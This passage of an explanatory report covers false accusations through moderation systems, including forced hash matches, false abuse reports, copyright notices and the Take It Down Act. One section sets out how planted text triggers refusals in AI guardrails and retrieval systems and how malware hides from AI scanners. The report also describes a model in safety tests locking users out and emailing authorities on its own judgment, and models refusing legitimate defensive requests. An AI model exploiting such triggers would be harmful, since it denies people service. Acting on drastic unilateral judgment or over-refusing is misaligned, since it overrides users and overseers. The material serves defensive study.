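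But somebody has to think to request a proof for a particular photograph, and nobody can request one for every lawful picture. Certification also depends on the groups that approve the list. If they approve a bad list through carelessness or under pressure, the cryptography proves only that they approved it. Even a correct list doesn't protect against forced matches, because the attacker alters a harmless picture to match an entry already on the list. Notification helps the victim of a forced match, but only after the service has seen the picture.

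### What a false accusation costs

In August 2022, the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs as child sexual abuse material, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost access to emails, contacts and years of family photographs.

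This was an error, not an attack. The photographs were new, and Google had flagged them using machine learning, which can detect pictures nobody has seen before, rather than a list of known images. Human review is less reliable here than with a forced match on a picture of a dog, because the photographs really did show a naked child, and a reviewer needed to know why the father had taken them to see that they were innocent.

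In July 2025, the BBC reported on three people whose Instagram accounts Meta had disabled for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored the accounts after journalists raised the cases. These cases, too, were reported as errors, with no sign that anyone had caused them deliberately.

The father's experience seems to reflect a wider practice. Prokos and colleagues write that providers often ban the accounts of people they report, even when the police decide that the match was false. An attacker may therefore be able to do lasting damage by fooling the company's own reviewer, without convincing the police or a court.

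### The dispute over scanning

Apple delayed NeuralHash after the first forced matches appeared and abandoned the plan in 2022. It later said such a scanner would give data thieves new weaknesses to look for and use, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026).

Defenders of scanning emphasise the children whose abuse the pictures record. Struppek and colleagues note that NCMEC received more than 21 million reports of online child sexual exploitation in 2020. When the West Virginia Attorney General, JB McCuskey, sued Apple in February 2026, he accused it of "re-victimizing children by allowing these images to be stored and shared" and argued that other companies already use standard detection tools. The Kansas Attorney General criticised Apple for reporting far less of this material than other platforms, and cited Apple's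 earlier assurance that its system would almost never flag innocent people.

Courts have not forced Apple to revive the plan. In July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a separate lawsuit by victims and said lawmakers should act to protect children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). West Virginia's case was still pending at the time.

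Abelson and colleagues object mainly to scanning on people's own devices. They argue that attackers can study the scanning software and test attacks on it, and that governments would press companies to search for other material. They also warn that messaging services carry many billions of messages a day, so an error rate of one in a thousand would leave millions for people to check.

Their last figure doesn't fit Apple's design, which had a far lower measured error rate and acted only after about 30 matches. Their point about attackers is stronger, since programmers forced matches within days of getting the code. The prediction that governments would expand the search is harder to test, but Apple mainly answered it by promising to refuse such requests, and users would have had to trust that promise.

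The two sides are partly talking about different systems. When a company scans pictures on its own servers, it can keep the hashing method secret and have a person check each match without exposing anything the company couldn't already see. Forced matches are then mostly a nuisance, if the company does check before it closes an account. On a private device or in an encrypted service, attackers can learn the method and a false match can reveal a private picture, so the hash needs to be much more resistant to attack.

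## Content planted to make AI systems refuse or raise an alarm

AI systems read a lot of text that their users didn't write. When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page or check a file, the software usually gives the model the request and the outside material as one text. Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the model can't reliably tell where the instructions end and the file begins.

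A safeguard may react to content planted by a stranger as if the user had asked for something harmful. The user then gets no answer and may appear to have broken the rules. The owner of the material that contains it can also be harmed. For example, if planted content on a shop's website triggers refusals, AI assistants can't tell customers what the shop sells.

### Harmless words that cause refusals

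Some safeguards are part of the model, which developers train to decline harmful requests. Others are separate programs, often called guardrails, that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Both make mistakes even when no one is attacking them.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains one reason models refuse harmless requests. The harmful requests that developers use in training also contain harmless content, and the model learns to associate both with refusing. For example, a request for help robbing a bank could make a model more likely to refuse ordinary questions about banks. The harmless requests that models refused were more similar to the harmless training content, in the models' internal representations, than the ones they answered.

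*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured mistaken refusals in 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The models refused 12.2 percent of requests, although every request was legitimate. They refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without them. Nobody had planted these words, which defenders normally use in their work.

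### Blocking one person's requests

An attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) added a short phrase to harmless requests and measured how many a safeguard then blocked. Their main target was Llama Guard 3, an open model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. The ranges in the table cover different positions for the phrase and, in the first row, different limits on its wording.

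| Safeguard | What the attacker can see | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | the model's internal parameters | 82–99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | only its answers | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | only its answers | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | only its answers | 12–16% |

Phrases developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7 percent of requests when researchers reused them on GPT-4o. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current commercial services.

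The attacker also needs a way to change what the victim sends. The researchers assumed that the victim's software adds a stored template to every request, and that the attacker alters this template through a security flaw or tricks the victim into installing a malicious one. An attacker with this access could crash the program instead, but a refusal is less likely to make the victim suspect an attack. If the provider also counted blocked requests against the account, the victim could come under suspicion, though the experiments did not test this.

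### Blocker documents

Many AI systems search collections that strangers can add to, such as reviews or web pages, which makes it easier to plant a document. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds the few documents closest to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that a single added "blocker" document can stop the system from answering a chosen question. The model responds that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe, even if the other documents it received contain the answer.

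They suggest that a business owner might plant content that triggers refusals to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries. A competitor could presumably use the same method to suppress good reviews. Users can check a false answer against other sources, but a refusal gives them nothing to check.

Later studies tried other kinds of planted text. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, used text that sets off the model's safeguards. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, instead made models give fluent but noncommittal answers. The table shows how often the attacks worked on questions the systems had previously answered.

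| Study | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | six small and medium open models | 28–73% |
| Shafran and colleagues, reusing blockers made for those models | eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 0–13% |
| Suo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 25–79% |
| Suo and colleagues | Gemini | 48–91% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | mainly small open models | above 79% |

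The highest GPT-4 and Gemini figures come from a set of questions that require combining several facts. Suo and colleagues excluded the 43 percent of those questions that the system had failed to answer before any attack. Models that are already close to refusing are probably easier to push into it. On the other two sets, the attack stopped GPT-4 from answering about a quarter of the questions and Gemini from answering about half.

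Shafran and colleagues also made blockers specifically for three commercial models, using ten questions for each model. The blockers worked on three questions for GPT-4o mini, three for Gemini 1.5 Flash and one for GPT-4o. The weak results for reused blockers therefore don't show that large models are immune.

A model that is more careful about harmful content may be easier to block. Shafran and colleagues compared three models on a trustworthiness benchmark, and the highest-ranked, Llama-2-7B, was the most vulnerable to the attack. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is plausible because the attack exploits a model's tendency to refuse.

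Their blockers were mostly gibberish, so a filter that looks for unnatural text could find them. The vague answers in the 2026 study are harder to detect, because the planted documents read naturally enough to pass such a filter and users are likely to assume that the collection doesn't cover their question.

### Anthropic's refusal test string

The best-documented refusal trigger outside the laboratory was a test string in Anthropic's developer documentation. In September 2025, the page *Handle streaming refusals* included this string of characters, which made Claude refuse so that developers could check that their software coped when Claude stopped in the middle of an answer.

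Anyone could also put the string where Claude would read it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that one copy could make Claude refuse every new message in a conversation until someone removed it from the history, because many programs send the whole history to the model each time. Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled this response to the string by May 2026.

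Some people used the string to keep AI away from their own work. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a blog to reduce AI-generated spam. The software project DokuWiki included it in a file of instructions for AI agents, with a notice linking it to a campaign against such agents. The string also affected ordinary readers. When Aphyr asked Claude about the blog, Aphyr got a notice that safety filters had flagged the chat, and a reader who only wanted a summary would have got the same notice.

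In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent run by Bryan Jacobs that had been writing articles in breach of Wikipedia's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an editor posted the string and the agent fell silent. A second attempt about a week later failed, apparently because Jacobs had changed the code. The agent then posted a complaint calling the tactic harassment. Jacobs also objected to it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*.

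The editors deliberately used a refusal trigger against another party, but they were defending their site from an agent that had broken its rules. The case still shows how misleading a planted trigger can be. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, reports that the logs showed "usage policy violations" instead of errors, which made the agent's behaviour look like the problem. The first response was therefore to remove its Wikipedia task. That didn't help, because the string was still in the agent's history, and finding the cause took twelve hours.

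### Malware that makes scanners refuse

Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports that at least one malware developer put text about nuclear and biological weapons in spyware to hide the malicious code from AI scanners. The text doesn't affect how the program runs, but it can make a scanner refuse to continue before it reaches that code.

Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, tested a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that used this trick. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis no matter how he submitted the file. Gemini's blocked it in the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the danger before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal.

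This attack is documented and deliberate, and it endangers anyone who installs the software. But the attackers put the text in their own file to hide that file. Someone could put similar text in an innocent company's shared documents to make them unreadable to AI, though there is no public report of anyone doing so.

### AI systems that report people

AI systems can also raise an alarm about a person. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, describes test scenarios that involved serious wrongdoing by users. When the model had access to a command line and instructions such as "take initiative", it frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quotes the company's warning that this could misfire if users gave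 the model "incomplete or misleading information".

The warning is about mistakes, but someone could also supply misleading information on purpose. An AI agent that reads a company's email might find a forged invoice and take it as evidence of fraud. An employee who found the same invoice could ask a colleague about it before accusing anyone. But the behaviour in the system card occurred under unusual conditions, and the police referrals made public so far came from AI companies, not from models acting alone.

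### From an account flag to the police

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists automated classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and user reports as ways an account can come under suspicion. A forced hash match on an uploaded picture or a false report could therefore start a review.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that people review flagged activity in context because automated systems may miss "intent or nuance". Reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or find an offence that justifies a ban, which the user can appeal. The threshold for involving the police is higher. Futurism reporter Al-Sibai quoted OpenAI's 2025 rule that it may refer a case to the police if human reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

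A 2026 Florida case shows the whole process. A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst had described to ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend. According to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* ("The first person arrested after AI called the police"), on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (2026), an automated system flagged the chats, a human team reviewed them, and OpenAI reported them to the FBI. The FBI passed them to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the chats with messages he had sent her.

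The detectives had also visited the ex-girlfriend first to check that she was safe, 凤凰网 reports in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) ("Florida man described plan to kill ex-girlfriend to ChatGPT, OpenAI reported him"). In August, the man pleaded guilty to three charges. The accusation was not false, but the detectives' checks would also protect an innocent person. Someone who broke into an account and typed threats could fool OpenAI's reviewers, but the supposed target's phone would normally hold no matching messages.

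The police file contained the man's messages to ChatGPT but not its replies. That omission could be serious in another case, because the replies might show that the user was writing a crime story.

OpenAI reported making more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The number of mistaken referrals is therefore unknown. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counted two referrals by Anthropic in six weeks and found no published threshold for either.

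There is no publicly documented case of someone planting content to make an AI company suspend an innocent person's account or report that person to the police. Such a case might be hard to recognise, because the company's records would show the forbidden text arriving through the victim's account.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to separate the user's words from outside text. Shafran and colleagues tested SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions inside documents. It cut the success rate of their blockers from 25–60 percent to 5–20 percent, but it may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. Another method, StruQ, made the blockers more effective in eight of nine comparisons. A provider also can't exempt outside text from its safeguards altogether, because a user could then put a forbidden request in a file and ask the model to carry it out.

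Making a safeguard harder to trigger can also make it miss real abuse. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two existing defences on the safeguards they had attacked, and at least 40 percent of the attacks still worked. When there was no attack, the defended safeguards caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests, and their false positive rate rose above 10 percent.

A system could also leave out the document that caused the problem and answer from the rest. This would restore the service for the user, but the document's owner would still be shut out. Skipping content is risky for security scanners, because the part that causes the refusal may be there to hide something. If a model refuses to read a file, Cohen advises sending the file to other detection tools or a person. Ordinary detection methods still worked on the malware that he and Schneier described.

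The Wikipedia agent's operator would have saved much of those twelve hours if the refusal had included the source of the trigger. Anthropic's current version of *Handle streaming refusals* no longer lists the test string. A refusal now comes with a policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. These show a developer what kind of rule was involved, but the category alone doesn't identify the web page or file that triggered the refusal. More detail would help honest users, but also people trying to get harmful requests past the safeguard.

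Guardrails also need a limit on how long they spend on a document. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes laboratory attacks in which planted text made guardrails respond up to 148 times more slowly. One document could also delay other AI agents that shared the guardrail. When a check reaches the limit, the operator has to choose between blocking harmless work and letting unchecked material through. Some systems let it through, so the attack also disabled the protection.

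Human review before any report to the police protects people from an automated mistake, but it takes time and exposes private conversations to strangers. A strict threshold such as OpenAI's "imminent threat" protects people who are venting or writing fiction, but some real threats will go unreported because they seemed too vague when reviewed.

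## False abuse reports and takedown notices

Filing a false abuse report takes no technical skill. Someone only has to claim that an account is fake, that a video infringes copyright or that a picture was published without the consent of the person in it, and the platform has to decide whether to believe the claim. Platforms make reporting easy because victims need help quickly and may not have an account on the service where the abuse appears.

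### From report to appeal

To file a report, a person usually picks a reason from a menu, such as spam, impersonation or self-harm. Platforms rarely ask for proof of identity at this stage, and the reported person may learn almost nothing about the complaint. Kayser-Bril (2021) interviewed an atheist in Belfast for *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch. The man's name was on a list of targets for false reports. He said that Facebook had blocked "hundreds" of his posts over seven years, but he could not find out whether the people behind the list had reported him.

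Software then sorts the reports, because there are too many for people to read. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses automated systems and human review, according to a 2023 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica. Meta doesn't publish how much weight it gives to the number of reports. Kayser-Bril monitored a group of teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who acted as if the number mattered. Each could use several accounts and a simple script to report a user hundreds of times in a few clicks, and Facebook suspended the target after several such reports.

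A hundred complaints about an account are good evidence that something is wrong with it if they come from a hundred strangers, but not if one teenager sent them all with a script. The software that sorts reports has to tell these cases apart, which is harder when the accounts sending them look like those of ordinary users.

If a report reaches a human reviewer, the reviewer can often settle it by looking at the post. Nudity, for example, is usually obvious. But many reports depend on facts that the post doesn't show.

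| Claim in the report | What the reviewer would need to know |
|---|---|
| This account impersonates someone | Which of the two accounts belongs to the real person |
| This video infringes my copyright | Who made the work, and who has permission to use it |
| This intimate picture is online without my consent | Whether the person agreed, and whether that person sent the report |
| The owner of this account has died | Whether the owner is alive |

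In 2021, according to ProPublica, someone got Instagram to lock the account of its head, Adam Mosseri, by falsely reporting that he had died.

The penalty usually comes before the accused person can answer. Mosseri's account was back within an hour, but ordinary users have a much harder time. Every victim of mass-reporting groups Kayser-Bril interviewed called the appeals process illusory. A Dutch teenager with over 20,000 Instagram followers had to switch to a "business" account before she could reach anyone at Facebook. She recovered her account after each of five or six reports in two years, then lost it again two days after speaking to Kayser-Bril. A publisher of feminist books in Norway said that only personal contacts at Facebook had ever got a post or account restored. The people Meta wrongly banned over child exploitation in 2025 also got their accounts back only after journalists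 asked about them.

Attackers can also abuse the appeal process. One 16-year-old in the group told Kayser-Bril that he waited for an account to be suspended, then wrote to Facebook claiming to be its rightful owner. Facebook asked for a photograph of him, accepted it and gave him the account, which he sold for $20 to $50. The photograph showed that he was a real person, but apparently nobody compared it with the pictures on the account.

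### Paid bans

ProPublica investigated a person or group known as OBN, who advertised on the messaging service Telegram and charged jilted lovers, jealous friends and business rivals to get other people's accounts suspended. OBN then often offered to restore the victim's account for up to $5,000. If the victim paid, the account might come back for a few days before it was banned again and OBN demanded another payment.

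OBN's methods included hacking into accounts to post offensive material and filing false impersonation reports. For the impersonation reports, OBN made a verified account, one with Instagram's blue tick, look like the victim's, then reported the victim as the impostor. The tick is meant to help people recognise the genuine account, but here it made the fake one more credible.

More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers combined, told ProPublica that they had lost their accounts temporarily or permanently shortly after OBN threatened them. One was Kristian Murphy, a music manager who said his account earned $15,000 to $20,000 a month. He received threats just after midnight, and when he woke up, Instagram had disabled the account.

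Kay Jenkins, an estate agent and model in Miami, lost her account after an acquaintance became jealous of her. She later paid OBN $5,000 to restore it and, when that failed, paid $8,000 to a man she believed was OBN's contact inside Meta. The contact was also OBN, using a real employee's name and photograph. The employee had nothing to do with the fraud, but he and his family received threats for years from people who believed he was involved.

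OBN's victims were often adult performers or models whose pictures came close to breaking Instagram's rules on nudity. That makes a false report more plausible to a reviewer. It also makes the ban harder to contest, because a second reviewer may find another picture that does break a rule.

OBN claimed to have made "about $300k just off banning and unbanning pages". Nobody has confirmed this figure, and people who sell bans have reason to exaggerate. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that OBN had short-term success getting accounts removed, but said OBN had most often scammed people by falsely claiming to be able to ban and restore accounts. This is plausible because anyone who threatens enough accounts will eventually see Meta suspend one for an unrelated reason, and can then take credit and offer to restore the account.

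But bluffing doesn't easily explain Murphy's case, where the threat came a few hours before the ban. The case of Joey Hickson, a marketer, is less clear. OBN taunted him about a legal letter from Meta's lawyers before he had seen it, and claimed that its fabricated accusations had prompted the letter. Meta says Hickson had broken its rules and that it was right to remove his accounts.

Meta banned a man it linked to OBN and sent him a legal warning in March 2023, about two weeks after ProPublica asked the company about the case. The man denied being OBN. OBN announced that the banning business was ending but kept selling other Instagram services.

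Victims had little legal recourse against Meta. Tiara Johnson, a former adult performer with more than 2.8 million followers, sued the company for breach of contract over her lost account. Her evidence included messages in which OBN said someone had paid $3,000 for the ban. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no obligation to provide her with an account.

### Reports against critics and minorities

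Other groups file false reports for political or religious reasons. On 31 August 2020, Facebook suspended a network based in Pakistan that included 453 Facebook accounts, 107 Instagram accounts, 103 pages and 78 groups. About 1.1 million users belonged to the groups. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty*, which examined part of the network, found that its pages had been urging followers since May to report members of the Ahmadi religious minority and people who criticised Islam or Pakistan's government or military. The network gave followers links that opened Facebook's reporting form for a particular person, a browser extension that automated the reports, and tutorials on making fake accounts to file more.

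The network boasted of more than 200 successes. The Stanford researchers could not confirm that reports had caused any of the removals, and they noted that some of the targets had clearly broken Facebook's rules, for instance by using insulting fake names. A report can be accurate even if the person who files it only wants to silence someone. Mass reporting is therefore difficult to measure from outside, because a researcher who sees that an account has disappeared has to find out both whether reports caused the removal and whether it was justified.

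A few months later, Kayser-Bril found a Pakistani group that sold a similar browser extension for $10 and updated its list of targets about twice a month. The group may or may not have been connected to the network Facebook had removed. He counted about 400 targets in forty countries, including Ahmadis, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists, journalists and advocates of LGBTQ rights. The group mostly reported them for "fake account" or "religious hatred".

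Kayser-Bril also surveyed 75 Facebook users in Britain, 21 of whom said Facebook had blocked or suspended them. The sample was not representative, and some of those suspensions were presumably justified, so the survey can't show how common false reports are.

In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam for mass reporting. According to Meta, the network's members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. Some also made fake accounts in their targets' names and reported the real accounts as fake, much as OBN did for money. Meta can see who files a report, so its finding that the complaints were coordinated is stronger evidence than an outsider could collect. Meta didn't say how many critics had wrongly lost their accounts.

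### Copyright notices

Copyright law gives a false accuser more power than an ordinary report does, because a platform that ignores a copyright notice can face an expensive lawsuit. The United States set up the procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, usually called the DMCA, and large platforms use it worldwide. It works as follows:

1. The sender identifies the original work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender also swears, under penalty of perjury, to be the copyright owner or to act for the owner.
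2. The platform removes the copy promptly. In return, the law protects it from having to pay damages for what its users post.
3. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, which says under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.
4. If the sender doesn't sue, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 working days.

Two weeks offline is a long time for a news story or an election video. The counter-notice must also include the person's name and address, which the platform passes to whoever sent the takedown notice, so an anonymous critic may prefer to leave the material offline.

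In spring 2026, Google removed an investigation by the trade magazine Press Gazette from its search results within days of publication, after receiving a false copyright notice. The investigation was about a company that bought respected news sites and filled them with gambling links. According to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026), the sender claimed that Press Gazette had copied another article "word for word". The supposed original was an unrelated piece in The Verge about Google's efforts against such practices. Google also removed a follow-up article on the site Search Engine Land from its results after a second notice.

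Anyone who opened the two articles would have seen that they had nothing in common. Techdirt describes Google as much more aggressive than most sites in rejecting false notices, so this one probably got through because nobody compared the texts. The removal was brief, partly because Google publishes the notices it receives, which let Press Gazette read the complaint and expose it. Someone banned on Instagram usually can't see what the accuser wrote. The notice listed its sender only as "US Hub", and nobody has established who was behind it.

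In the opinion article *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, Butler (2026) accuses politicians of using copyright notices in the same way against critical news coverage.

#### Why penalties are rare

Under section 512(f) of the Act, a victim can sue someone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright. These cases are hard to win because the victim has to prove what the sender believed. US appeal courts have held that a sender who honestly believed the claim is not liable, even if the belief was unreasonable. The victim also has to find the sender, who may have used a false name or live abroad, and prove a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit. The threat of perjury covers only the sender's claim to represent the copyright owner, not the claim of infringement.

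Most faulty notices are probably mistakes. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. In about one request in 25, the targeted material plainly didn't match the work it had supposedly copied. Nearly 30 percent of requests were of questionable validity. Large copyright owners send most of these requests automatically, and their software makes errors. The figures therefore show how carelessly people and programs used the system, but they don't measure how many false claims were deliberate.

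The large volume of careless notices also helps people who file false ones on purpose. A platform that receives millions of requests has to automate its responses, and a deliberately false notice looks much like the thousands sent by mistake.

#### Forged notices that blamed the copyright owner

In 2022 the games company Bungie sued a YouTube user, Nicholas Minor, over forged takedown notices. According to Bungie's complaint, Minor had uploaded music from one of Bungie's games, and YouTube had removed it. Minor then set up email accounts that imitated the company Bungie employed to protect its copyrights, and sent 96 false notices in Bungie's name. In response, YouTube removed videos by well-known fans of the game, as well as some of Bungie's own.

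The false takedown notices in *Bungie v. Minor* harmed both fans and Bungie. The fans lost their videos and risked losing their channels, and they blamed Bungie, which seemed to be attacking the people who promoted its game. Bungie had to persuade its own customers that the notices sent in its name were false, and it could do so partly because some of its own videos had been taken down too. Joe Doll had been wrongly blamed in the same way in 1997, when angry strangers retaliated against him for spam he hadn't sent.

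In November 2023, Google sued two people in Vietnam over a much larger operation, accusing them of using at least 65 Google accounts to file thousands of false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Many of these addresses belonged to online shops that competed with the defendants' own, and Google said the removals had cost businesses millions of dollars. Google could link the accounts and afford to sue, but few victims could have uncovered the scheme themselves, because each saw only the notices against their own pages.

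### The Take It Down Act

Since 19 May 2026, the US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms to remove intimate pictures and videos published without the consent of the person they show, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to remove the picture or video and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

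The law borrows the idea of a notice from copyright but leaves out most of the safeguards.

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown or an authorised representative |
| Statement required | Good-faith belief, plus authority to act under penalty of perjury | Good-faith belief that the person did not consent |
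| Deadline for the platform | Promptly | 48 hours |
| Reply by the person who posted it | Counter-notice and restoration | None required |
| Penalty for a false request | Damages, which courts rarely award | None in the Act |

Soon after the Take It Down Act passed, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that it has no counter-notice. Law professor Miers (2025) adds in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that a takedown request doesn't have to include a web address, and that the Act has no penalty for pretending to be the person in the picture. Miers expects most services to take requests at face value because they can't verify the sender's identity in 48 hours. The digital rights group EFF objects that the system threatens free expression, privacy and due process.

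Critics also worry about who will use the Take It Down Act. President Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Miers fears that officials will use it against satire. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn sees a particular danger for sex workers and queer and trans people.

A reviewer who looks at the material can quickly reject some false requests, such as one against a newspaper article with no intimate picture, which the Act doesn't cover. A real intimate picture that its subject published willingly is harder to judge. An impostor could claim to be an adult performer who never agreed to the picture, and the reviewer would have little to check except the impostor's word. OBN chose many adult performers as victims when the only tool was Instagram's own reporting form. There is no public report of anyone using the Act in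 this way.

A false request could also affect other platforms. The FTC's guide for businesses suggests that platforms hash the pictures they remove, to stop them from reappearing, and share the hashes with organisations that help other platforms do the same. This spares victims from chasing every copy. But if the first platform believed an impostor, the others might block a lawful picture without anyone examining the original claim.

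#### The incentive to remove

Critics argue that platforms will remove almost anything on request, because keeping an illegal picture is expensive and removing a legal one costs them nearly nothing. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Let *p* be the chance that a request is genuine, *F* the fine for ignoring a genuine request, *q* the chance that the FTC actually imposes it, and *c* the cost to the platform of removing a lawful picture. A platform that cares only about money and doesn't investigate will save money by removing the picture if:

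p > c / (c + qF)

Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $50 in complaints and lost business. If the FTC fined every failure, removal would be the cheaper choice even if only one request in 1,000 were genuine. If it fined one failure in 1,000, removal would be cheaper only if about half of all requests were genuine. The strength of the incentive to remove content therefore depends on how strictly the FTC enforces the law and how strictly platforms expect it to.

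The Act adds to the incentive by protecting platforms from claims over pictures they remove in good faith, even if the pictures turn out to be lawful. Miers and Pfefferkorn both criticise this protection. The protection applies only when facts or circumstances make the unlawful publication "apparent". A platform that removed pictures without looking at them might find it hard to argue that anything was apparent, but someone would have to sue to test this.

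#### The first months

Supporters of the Act can point to early enforcement. The anti-exploitation group NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, describes several steps in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). The government seized two websites that distributed sexual deepfakes, and the FTC wrote to companies including Meta, Apple, Google's parent company and X to remind them of their duties. The FTC also warned 12 "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs. JURIST reports in *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) that the agency accused these services of giving people no way to request a removal.

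The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing AI-made intimate images. He was convicted under the Act's criminal provisions, which had been in force since 2025, so the case doesn't show whether the 48-hour removal rule works or invites abuse. Some cite the conviction as a success for the whole Act, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) lists it beside the start of the removal rules.

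Platforms are best placed to know how many requests are false, but they don't have to publish the number. When the rule took effect, Pfefferkorn asked them to report how many requests they received, how many they rejected and how many pictures they later restored. There still appears to be no public count. The FTC asks people to report platforms that fail to act, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to do so after 48 hours. Its guide for businesses doesn't mention false requests. If complaints to the agency become the main measure of how the law is working, that measure will cover pictures that platforms wrongly kept up but not those they wrongly removed.

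### When real victims report

Before the Act, platforms often did nothing for victims. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan. Researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people on X, then reported them while posing as the people shown. Half the reports used X's form for non-consensual nudity, and half were copyright notices.

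| Type of report | Images | Removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 | Three weeks of observation |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few images. Li concluded that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". This is the best evidence for the Take It Down Act, because a real victim who relied on X's own form would have waited three weeks without getting the images removed.

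The same result also suggests that liars could abuse copyright notices. X removed all 25 images reported in copyright notices from people who didn't exist, so whatever checks it made on the claims stopped none of them. However, the experiment wasn't designed to test X's identity checks, and X's rules prohibit that kind of image. Li expects the new law to help but also warns that mandatory fast removal "risks creating collateral damage".

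Poorly designed reporting forms can keep victims from getting images removed even when the law requires removal. Research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited in Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law*, found that platforms' reporting processes can be opaque and inconsistent. When the removal requirement took effect, Instagram's reporting menu had only a small note at the bottom of the screen, which led to a form outside the app, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports a worry that platforms will leave too many posts up.

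An identity check would stop some impostors, but it would also burden the people the law is meant to protect. The Act also covers websites that specialise in publishing such images. A woman who finds such images of herself on one of these sites would have to send her passport to the people exploiting her. If she refused, the site could reject her request as unverified.

Extra paperwork also burdens victims and liars unequally. Adding ten minutes to every request would seriously hinder someone who files hundreds of false reports, especially if a script couldn't complete the form. An impostor who wants one picture removed would lose ten minutes, while a victim whose pictures have spread to 60 websites would lose ten hours. Li points out that survivors have to search and report again whenever the pictures reappear somewhere new.

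## Reporting systems that are harder to abuse

Platforms have alternatives to lengthening their report forms. They can verify the evidence in a report, give less weight to unreliable reporters, require agreement between people who usually disagree, or let the accused person appeal.

### Proving that someone sent a message

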